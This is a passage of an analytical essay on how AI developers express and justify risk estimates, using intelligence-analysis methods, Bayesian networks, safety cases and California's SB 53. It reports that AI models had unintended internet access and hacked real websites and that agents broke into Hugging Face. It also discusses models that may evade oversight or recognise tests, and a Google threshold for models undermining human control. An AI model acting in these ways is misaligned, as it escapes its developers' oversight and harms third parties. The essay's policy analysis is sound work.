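Other claims can never be scored. Nobody can ethically test whether a team with Mythos 5 could take a new biological weapon from design to deployment, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model without its safeguards. Forecasts of catastrophe are almost as hard to score, even though the event would be unmistakable. Suppose Anthropic put the risk for the coming year at 0.1% and a critic put it at 2%. A year without a catastrophe would be 99.9% likely if Anthropic were right and 98% likely if the critic were, so it would favour Anthropic's estimate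 by a factor of only 1.02. Even 100 such years would favour it by a factor of less than seven if the risk stayed constant, and the models will change many times before then.

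## The bin Laden estimates of 2011 and the meaning of confidence

A company that replaces "low" with a percentage still has to tell readers how well founded the percentage is. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him several different percentages for the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, and he complained that the numbers left him more confused.

### Was he there?

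The CIA followed a man to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, because it suspected he was Osama bin Laden's former courier. Several clues suggested that bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, lived there, but much of the evidence would also fit if the resident were another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) uses journalists' accounts to reconstruct the debate about whether bin Laden was there.

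The question came up in roughly 40 intelligence reviews. At a key meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was in the compound as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most people seemed to be at about 80%, and some were at 40% or even 30%. The lowest estimate came from a "red team", a group of analysts told to challenge the evidence.

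Obama reportedly said the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He settled on odds of about fifty-fifty and ordered a raid. American forces found bin Laden and killed him. That outcome doesn't show that 95% was the best estimate, since every estimate Obama heard gave some chance that bin Laden was there.

The president had to guess whether the spread meant that the evidence was poor or that his advisers read good evidence differently. Morell thought people differed because of their past experience, since they had all seen the same intelligence. He had worked on the assessment of Iraq's weapons, which had made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial information. The red team's estimate was low because its job was to be sceptical. So the spread mostly reflected the advisers' assumptions and instructions.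 The president could learn little from it about how much evidence there was, or whether another month of surveillance would settle the question.

### One number from several

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that someone who has to act on a set of probabilities can always combine them into one. Suppose a player picks at random between two urns of 100 marbles, one with 40 red marbles and the other with 80, and then draws a marble. Her chance of drawing a red one is 60%, the average of 40% and 80%. A president who hears 40% from one adviser and 80% from another, and finds them equally credible, should also act on 60%. If he finds the second adviser twice as credible, he should act on 67%.

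The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give the red team less weight, because its instructions pushed its estimate down, and leaving it out raises the average to 78%. Some people thought the CIA team leader had read the evidence too hopefully, and leaving out that estimate as well lowers the average to 70%. Counting everyone in the room equally might give a higher figure, since most of them were near 80%. None of these methods produces the president's 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that he gave the low estimates too much weight, perhaps out of caution or because people tend to fall back on fifty-fifty when a question is complicated.

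Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. In one of their examples, two analysts both start with a 5% estimate that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either. If the two discoveries are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives about 84%. An AI company that averages its assessors' estimates has to give them all the same evidence first, or it may badly understate the danger.

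Assessors who know that their estimates will be averaged may also exaggerate to move the average toward their own view. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that advisers can already exaggerate, and that colleagues can give less weight to anyone they catch doing it. A company could also use the median, which one extreme estimate can hardly move.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument implies that if a company says only that a risk is "between 0.1% and 5%", and gives no reason to prefer any part of the range, a reader should act on the midpoint, about 2.6%, though the company may have meant something much closer to 0.1%. They make the same complaint about the word "remote", which could mean one in ten or one in a million. A range is still useful for showing how far opinions differ, but the company should publish its best estimate too.

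### Two judgements of 10%

Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true, and confidence is how well founded that probability is. Someone who has examined a fair coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50% and still have no idea how the next toss will land.

Suppose Harrow, the invented company, thinks there is a 10% chance that each of two models has crossed its hacking threshold. It has tested the first model for months, run a trial with 500 beginners and brought in three outside teams, whose estimates all fall between 8% and 12%. Nobody has tested the second model. Harrow gave it 10% because about one in ten similar Harrow models has crossed the threshold in the past.

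If Harrow has to decide today, it should treat the two models alike and apply safeguards to both. With the losses used earlier (1 unit for needless safeguards, 19 for missing ones), safeguards are worthwhile when the chance that they are needed is above 5%. Applying them gives an expected loss of 0.9 units for each model.

If Harrow can wait, it should treat the two models differently. Suppose a two-week test of the second model has a 90% chance of lowering the estimate to 2% and a 10% chance of raising it to 82%. Harrow would leave off the safeguards at 2% and apply them at 82%. This would reduce its expected loss from 0.9 to 0.36 units, so the test is worth running if the test and the delay together add less than 0.54 units of loss. Another test of the first model might move the estimate to 8% or 12%. Harrow would apply the safeguards either way, so it has no reason to run that test.

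Many people would be warier of the second model even if no test were possible. The economist Daniel Ellsberg found that most people prefer to bet on known odds. They choose an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles over one with an unknown mix, whether they are betting on red or on black. Taken literally, this means they think each colour has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible. Friedman and Zeckhauser call such behaviour a fallacy. They also point out that caution makes people underestimate the probability of good news and overestimate the probability of a threat.

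Some decision theorists defend this kind of caution, arguing that when evidence is too thin to support a single probability, a careful person may prepare for the worst plausible one. If Harrow's best estimate is 3% but anything up to 15% is plausible, it would wait under the averaging rule and apply safeguards under the worst-case rule. A company could reasonably choose either rule, but it should state its choice in its standard of proof and report its best estimate unchanged. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether 15% is the company's best estimate or the worst case it is preparing for.

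### High, moderate and low

ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A reader of "we have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" may take "moderate" as a comment on the evidence or as a hint that the attack is only fairly likely. The 2002 Iraq estimate mixed the two when it expressed moderate confidence that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within several years.

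National Intelligence Estimates have usually defined the three levels along these lines:

- **High:** the information is good, or the question allows a solid judgement. The judgement can still be wrong.
- **Moderate:** the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence.
- **Low:** the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or the analysts have serious concerns about their sources.

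Each confidence level combines several criteria, so an analyst with one excellent but uncorroborated source could defend "high" by citing the quality of the information or "moderate" by citing the lack of corroboration.

Senior officials also confuse confidence with likelihood. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, described the Abbottabad estimates as percentages "of confidence", though they were estimates of likelihood. He later signed the 2015 version of ICD 203. One journalist reported that most people at the March meeting put their "confidence level" at about 80%. Friedman and Zeckhauser say that people routinely confuse the two, but these examples don't establish how often it happens.

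AI companies can leave readers equally unsure. When Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below the novel-weapons threshold, the company could have meant that the model was fairly likely to have crossed the threshold, or that it was unlikely to have done so but the tests were weak.

### How far an estimate could move

Friedman and Zeckhauser think that separating the two ideas isn't enough, because the usual confidence levels don't help anyone decide whether to wait. Few analysts seem to have had high confidence about Abbottabad, but by April 2011 the agencies may have used nearly every available means of learning about the compound. If so, waiting would have gained little and given bin Laden more time to notice the surveillance. The president needed to know how much the estimate might change, which Friedman and Zeckhauser call its responsiveness. They invent three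 reports he might have received, all starting from an estimate of 70%.

| What analysts expect within a month | Possible new estimates | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No new information, only further study | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | Lowest |
| Some useful information | 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in twenty) | In between |
| Possibly decisive information | 100% (35% chance), 0% (15% chance) or still 70% (50% chance) | Highest |

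In each row, the possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, average 70%. They must, because an analyst who expects her estimate to rise should raise it now. Outsiders can use this rule to check a company's estimates. If a company puts a risk at 1% but says there is an even chance that its next test will raise the figure to 5%, its numbers are inconsistent, because the average would be 2.5% even if the other outcomes reduced the risk to zero.

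In later work, Friedman and Zeckhauser divided confidence into three parts: the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the judgment. A company could report all three in a short paragraph, but it would have to display the range of opinion prominently. By contrast, the opening section of the 2002 Iraq estimate had 42 paragraphs supporting the main view, followed by a two-paragraph box of doubts about the nuclear programme (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2012, *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*).

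A company can manipulate responsiveness more easily than an intelligence agency can. A company decides which tests to run, so one that plans no more tests can truthfully report that its estimate is unlikely to change. It should therefore state the most informative test it could afford, how far the result could move the estimate, and whether it intends to run the test. A company also can't forecast how an unforeseen incident would change its estimate, and such an incident led Anthropic to change its rating.

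### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating, so The Next Web concludes that the new rating reflected uncertainty, "not new evidence". Mowshowitz also attributes the change to increased uncertainty.

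But the incidents were new evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Incidents like these weaken Anthropic's argument even if none of them involved severe misalignment. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that many of the company's claims rest on its having seen no severe misalignment and thinking it probably would have if there were any. Each missed incident makes it harder to believe that Anthropic would have noticed. The post adds that Anthropic became less confident in one of its supporting arguments after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

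Doubt about an argument can raise the risk itself, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 3% if it isn't. In February, the company thinks there is a 2% chance that the argument is unsound, so the overall risk is about 0.16%. After the incidents, it raises that 2% to 10%, and the overall risk rises to 0.39%, even though the risk if the argument is sound is still 0.1%. Doubt has this effect on a small risk because the risk can rise far above 0.1% but can't fall far below it.

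On this reading, Anthropic was right to raise the rating and could have called it a higher estimate instead of a precaution. Mowshowitz reasons similarly, without the numbers. He would call the risk at least "low" even if he accepted Anthropic's main claims, because the whole way of modelling the risk might be wrong. But Anthropic may have left its estimate unchanged and chosen a more worrying word to be safe, and the word "low" is compatible with either explanation. Friedman and Zeckhauser would object to the second, since caution belongs in the decision and not in the probability.

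People inside Anthropic disagreed about the change. The company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents, had it review the draft report, and published the review. According to the review, the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A model's review of its own developer is a weak source, but Anthropic could tell whether this was true, and it called the review's criticisms fair. Anthropic could have asked those senior people for their estimates and published the range.

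Outside review added little evidence. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could find faults in the reasoning but couldn't check whether Anthropic had missed other incidents.

Anthropic does list limitations, including that its models may be better at evading oversight and may recognise tests more often than it believes. It could also estimate how much each limitation would change the risk if true, and name the evidence it was still waiting for. According to the forum post, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) when it published the report.

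With likelihood and confidence apart, the judgement might read as follows. The numbers, the dates and the promised review are invented.

> **Likelihood.** We estimate a 0.4% chance that misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5 or Model 2 will cause a catastrophe, as defined in this report, by the end of February 2027. Our February estimate, for the models we had then, was 0.2% over a similar period. **Confidence.** The evidence behind this estimate is weak. It depends on our noticing misbehaviour, and we recently missed three intrusions until we searched old records. Senior staff who read the same evidence gave estimates from 0.05% to 2%. We will finish reviewing the AISI transcripts and a wider sample of old records by 31 October. We see a 10% chance that this review will raise our estimate to about 2.2%, and a 90% chance that it will lower the estimate to about 0.2%.

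A reader could check that the last two figures average 0.4% and ask in November what the review had found. If the review had found nothing and Anthropic kept its estimate at 0.4%, the company would have to explain why.

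## Other remedies: modelled risk, earlier warning levels and safety cases

Analytic standards cover how to state and defend a probability, but not how to calculate one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed calculating it with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables and their probabilities. Other remedies for vague thresholds are warning levels that a model would reach before the threshold itself, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

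### The trouble with cyber thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, make five criticisms of companies' thresholds for help with cyberattacks. Two also apply to the biological thresholds, which use vague words such as "meaningful" and "material" and have unclear baselines. Amazon, for instance, compares its model with "other publicly available research or tools", so the threshold rises whenever anyone releases a better model. Jackson and colleagues worry that such comparisons make growing danger look like ordinary progress.

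They also find that companies often don't specify whether they are assessing a model alone or in the hands of a particular kind of attacker, and that thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs with no probabilities attached. They think companies concentrate too much on novel, spectacular attacks and may miss gradual improvements in common ones, such as phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal information or money). Part of this last criticism is now out of date. In January 2026, they described an AI system breaking into a fully patched company network by itself as a low-probability event. By September, OpenAI had found that Astra met its Critical threshold, which covers attacks of comparable difficulty.

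A few companies have tried numerical thresholds. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new security flaws. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

### A network with three variables

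In a Bayesian network, each variable has a few possible states, and arrows show which variables influence which. Its builders give every variable a table of probabilities. When new evidence changes one variable, software recalculates the others. Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing, in which an AI model's writing skill and a company's email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious email.

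Suppose Harrow, the invented company, builds a simple version. Before testing, its specialists estimate a 20% chance that its model writes phishing emails as well as an expert. They also think 20% of the companies attackers target have weak filters. They estimate the chance that an employee opens a given email as follows.

| | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level model | 50% | 5% |
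| Less skilled model | 10% | 1% |

If the model is expert-level, the overall chance is 14% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%). If it isn't, the chance is 2.8%. Harrow doesn't know which is true, so it weights each figure by how likely that case is and gets about 5%.

The model then passes a writing test. Harrow thinks an expert-level model would pass 90% of the time and a less skilled one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is expert-level rises from 20% to 43% (0.18 / 0.42), and the chance that an employee opens the email rises to 7.6%. If Harrow has promised stronger safeguards when that chance exceeds 7%, the model has crossed the threshold.

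Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards from an observed event. If an employee opens one of the model's emails, the probability that the model is expert-level rises from 43% to 79%. Jackson and colleagues suggest using this kind of reasoning to find which combinations of events could raise a risk above its limit.

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the answer moves.

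| Change to Harrow's inputs | Chance that an employee opens the email |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Specialists' initial estimate is 10%, not 20% | 5.6% |
| Specialists' initial estimate is 50% | 11.2% |
| A less skilled model would pass the test 60% of the time, not 30% | 5.9% |
| 10% of targets have weak filters, not 20% | 5.2% |
| 40% of targets have weak filters | 12.5% |

Three of the five changes would reverse Harrow's determination. The filters affect the result as much as anything Harrow knows about its model, so two teams could accept every test result and still disagree because one thinks companies have better email security. A model could also cross the threshold because its targets let their filters go out of date. That makes sense for a limit on risk, but would surprise a reader who expected the threshold to measure the model's ability.

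The network doesn't remove vague words either. Jackson and colleagues use "expert-level" as a state in their example of a variable, and someone still has to decide what it means. They suggest "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable" as possible states for the final result, and say that how much risk is intolerable is a question for society, not statistics. They concede that their sample threshold, which refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift", keeps some of the faults they criticise. Building a network, like stating a numeric likelihood, does at least expose the undefined terms.

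### Where the numbers come from

Harrow made up the 90% and 30% pass rates, and a real company might have to do much the same. Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. They suggest combining test results with records of past attacks, published research and expert opinion, and they expect collecting these inputs to take the most work.

They propose treating an expert's opinion as a small set of observations. Suppose an expert thinks 20% of employees would open a certain email, and the team gives this opinion the weight of 10 observations, as though 2 people in 10 had opened it. If 12 of 30 employees then open it in a real exercise, the combined estimate is 14 out of 40, or 35%. If the team had given the opinion the weight of 90 observations, the estimate would be 25%. The weight depends on how confident the expert is, so an overconfident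 expert's opinion could outweigh good data.

Published data can be just as hard to use. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. Human experts did about as well as the AI. The uplift is therefore 42 percentage points over ordinary phishing but roughly zero over human experts, and nothing in the network determines which baseline its builders should use. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products. A source grader would mark down such a report, like a company's survey of its own staff, because the source has an interest in the result.

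*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) goes further and builds nine quantitative risk models. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. For example, if 100 groups each made 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeeded and each success cost $200,000, the annual damage would be $20 million. Because the factors are multiplied, modest disagreements about each one can produce a large disagreement about the total. If one expert's figure for each factor is 1.8 times another's, their totals differ more than tenfold.

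Murray and colleagues asked specialists how these factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular hacking tasks. They approached 43 people, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and revise them after a group discussion. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave a figure only a third of the baseline without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might hope, but others barely did.

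Finding enough specialists for all nine scenarios was impractical, so Murray and colleagues had a language model play five invented experts for the other eight. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. In two other scenarios, the simulated experts' figures implied that the AI of late 2025 had reduced the risk, partly because their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average.

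Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree. That benefit is also the best argument for using a network in a determination. An outsider who rejects Harrow's figure for weak filters can replace it and recalculate the result in seconds.

An earlier workshop gives some evidence on whether two teams would agree. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups of experts estimated how likely attackers would be to develop and use malware with help from AI models of different abilities. Their answers diverged because each group had settled on a different line of reasoning during its discussion. Only seven people stayed to the end, so this is weak evidence, but it shows how discussion can lead each team to agree on a different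 answer.

### Warning levels below the main threshold

A company can also respond to partial evidence by setting a lower threshold. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added two "tracked capability levels" to its framework to identify less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would do "significant" but not "severe" harm. The other covers models whose stealth and situational awareness might allow them to undermine human control. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google assesses the risk and applies proportionate safeguards, whereas its alert thresholds only indicate that a model may be approaching a main threshold.

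*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier response but criticises the wording. Google doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. The level for stealth applies when it "cannot be ruled out" that a model significantly undermines human control, but the post points out that Google doesn't specify which tests would settle that question or who can block a release. The lower thresholds Google has added prompt an earlier response, but their vague wording makes them no easier to check than the existing ones.

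Warning levels would be easier to check if each depended on a result the company could collect. In biology, a company could set levels between its thresholds for known and novel weapons, based on how much time a model saves or how often experts have to correct it. Suppose Anthropic had promised extra protections once graders estimated that people without the model would need at least ten working days to reproduce a report that a team had produced with it. In the November exercises, the estimates were 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 for Claude Mythos 5.2, so only Mythos 5.2 would have reached the level.

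An earlier warning level would also reduce the asymmetry that makes "not crossed" the easier conclusion. One strong result would be enough to trigger a response, and the company would have to justify not responding. The company could choose the level before seeing the results, which would leave less room for wishful thinking.

Graders still have to estimate the number of days, and it depends on the task, so a ten-day level would have meant something else in Anthropic's June exercise. A company that changed its exercise would need to run the old and new versions side by side on at least one model. A company could also choose results that are easy to measure but have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's November exercises, for example, the teams saved many days of work on reports that scored poorly for feasibility.

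### How much confidence a safety case can support

A safety case begins with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines an example whose main claim is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One supporting claim is that, even without safeguards, the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks. Another is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Flynn and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind reviews such arguments before it launches a model that has reached one of its main thresholds, and before large internal deployments of models that have reached its main thresholds for AI research.

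*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculates how sure a company would need to be of each part of an argument. For a fragment with only seven parts, 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part. Two methods give nearly the same answer:

- Multiplying the seven confidence levels gives 0.993⁷, or 95.2%. This assumes that the parts are independent.
- Adding up the seven doubts gives 7 × 0.7%, or 4.9%, which leaves 95.1%. This doesn't require independence, because the chance that at least one part fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

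The methods differ more when the doubts are larger. At 90% confidence in each of the seven parts, multiplying the confidences gives 48%, while adding the doubts leaves 30%. A full safety case has many more than seven parts, and some concern future events, such as whether attackers will find new ways to use a model. If one part fails, the main claim might still be true, but the argument no longer establishes it.

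A company can raise its confidence in a claim by making two separate arguments for it. If each argument has seven parts at 97% confidence, each holds with a probability of about 81%. The chance that both fail is then about 4%, so the company reaches about 96% confidence without needing 99.3% for any single part. The gain disappears if both arguments depend on the same doubtful assumption, for example that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. The company could also make a weaker claim, such as that harm above a certain amount has at most a given probability. It may be able to support this with more confidence than a claim of no risk.

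*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests using language models to simulate the experts, so that the estimates are reproducible. The ransomware comparison by Murray and colleagues is a reason for caution, since simulated experts might agree with each other and still be wrong by a factor of ten. The paper also recommends that people outside the company try to find flaws in the argument, and it reports that there are no standard guidelines for how AI developers should assess their confidence.

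OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

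*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its case, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate risk assessment. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to verify it. If nobody answers a priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

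The new rules let one dissenting leader stop a run. This addresses one of the Future of Life Institute's criticisms of OpenAI, that its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. But the writer of the dissent report and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI, and the public learns what an investigation into a serious incident found only once the investigation is over.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can restrain companies under commercial pressure. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis. They might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, and could end up approving dangerous work. He also objects that a review before release comes too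 late if someone steals the model first. OpenAI's guidelines partly address that objection because they apply during training and cover the security of the systems in which models run.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains why the engineering method is hard to transfer to AI. Engineers first define what belongs to the system and the conditions in which people will use it, usually with its intended use in mind. People use a general-purpose model in too many conditions to list briefly, and thresholds for weapons and hacking concern deliberate misuse.

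### The remedies side by side

The next table compares these remedies with analytic standards. The entries on cost are rough judgements.

| Remedy | What it mainly fixes | Can outsiders check it? | Would two teams agree? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic standards | How the company describes its evidence and final judgement | Yes, if the company publishes its reasoning | Untested for determinations; single graders of intelligence reports agree poorly | Low: writing and review |
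| Risk model | The calculation behind the judgement | Yes, if the company publishes every input | Only if they agree on the inputs | High: months of work by scarce experts |
| Earlier warning levels | The wording, if each level depends on a measured result | Yes, if they can repeat the test | Probably, while the test stays the same | Moderate: repeated trials and earlier safeguards |
| Safety case | The steps from evidence to judgement | Only with access to the evidence | Unknown, since no standard defines a sufficient case | High: specialist staff, challengers and possible delays |

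None of these remedies can replace a standard of proof. Harrow had to choose the 7% limit for its network, just as a company writing a safety case has to decide whether 95% confidence is enough.

Harrow could apply the remedies in sequence, using the ones that take less work to decide when the others are worthwhile. It could run a fixed set of tests on every model and build a risk model or a safety case only when a model reached a warning level. A model far below that level would need only a short determination that met the analytic standards.

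Risk models and safety cases also need the tools of intelligence analysis, because both depend on expert estimates. Harrow could score its experts' short-term forecasts and weight the experts by their records instead of by how confident they sound. Cooke's method, one of several that Jackson and colleagues mention for gathering expert opinion, does something similar by scoring experts on questions with known answers. The two workshop groups diverged, which is another reason to collect estimates before any discussion.

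An assessor could grade the source of each piece of evidence in a safety case and apply alternative-hypothesis analysis to the most important claims. OpenAI's dissent report would be a good place to examine rival explanations, such as that a model failed a test because it was poorly prompted. The reasons in the report deserve more weight than the dissenter's estimate of the risk, because someone told to find flaws will probably give a high figure, just as the red team told to doubt the evidence about bin Laden gave a low one.

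## California's frontier AI law and who can check a determination

Risk models, warning levels and safety cases all leave the company to decide whether it has followed its own rules. Since January 2026, California has been able to dispute that decision in court under *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

### What SB 53 requires

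The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their frameworks must describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify how precise those thresholds must be, so wording such as "significantly help" probably complies.

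The definition of catastrophic risk is firmer: a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. An attack that killed 200 people would meet this definition but fall well short of the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The law also sets a baseline by excluding information from a model if the public could get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is close to Google's baseline of a world without generative AI.

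When a company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

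A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that the penalty does little to deter a company such as OpenAI, which she says is worth $730 billion. The maximum penalty for one violation would be about 0.00014% of that.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore have a defence against a charge of misleading the public, but the text contains no such defence against a charge of failing to comply.

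It isn't always clear which document a company has to comply with. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, separate from its Preparedness Framework, though it still calls the latter its foundation. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and says it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Gallagher calls Anthropic's California framework much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. A court might therefore be unable to enforce the thresholds in Anthropic's Risk Reports. A knowingly false claim in one of those reports could still break the law, because the ban on misleading statements extends beyond the compliance framework.

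### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

The first public dispute over compliance began in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but couldn't rule it out after the model passed the preset marks on all three of the company's main hacking tests.

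Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, said OpenAI had broken its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The dispute is about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. For models with High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing severe harm on its own initiative. The column beside this requirement describes the risks, and one description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

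The Midas Project interpreted the High classification as enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model also has long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The column that states the requirement doesn't mention autonomy. A second table in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models that have long-range autonomy and are High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat that requirement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, took a similar view in a post that Nolan quotes, saying the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's reading has some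 basis, though, because the column of requirements is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only risk in that row that involves a model evading OpenAI's controls is the one that mentions autonomy.

If the Midas Project's interpretation is right, OpenAI has conceded much of the rest of its case. The company monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this wasn't adequate for the kind of safeguards report that internal deployment would need.

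OpenAI's own reading also requires it to show that the model lacks long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. In effect, it used opposite standards of proof in one document, treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy.

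The two abilities also overlap. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from end to end, which is close to its own example of long-range autonomy. A US government testing centre, CAISI, had seen the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This doesn't prove that the model could run a campaign without human direction, particularly one that involved deceiving people. But OpenAI didn't explain why it treated doubt about only one of the abilities as a reason for precaution.

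The Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty or court ruling over the release appears to have followed, so the sentence's meaning remains unsettled.

### Whether a vague commitment can be breached

A company can breach a vague commitment, but an outsider can prove it only in an extreme case. Suppose Harrow, the invented company, promises safeguards for any model that "significantly helps" beginners. If a large trial showed that its model tripled their success rate, and its own staff called the help enormous, a court could reasonably reject Harrow's finding of "no significant help". The court would have a much harder time rejecting that finding based on Harrow's original 40-person trial, which could support either answer. Promises about procedure are easier to enforce because whether Harrow ran a test before release is a question of fact.

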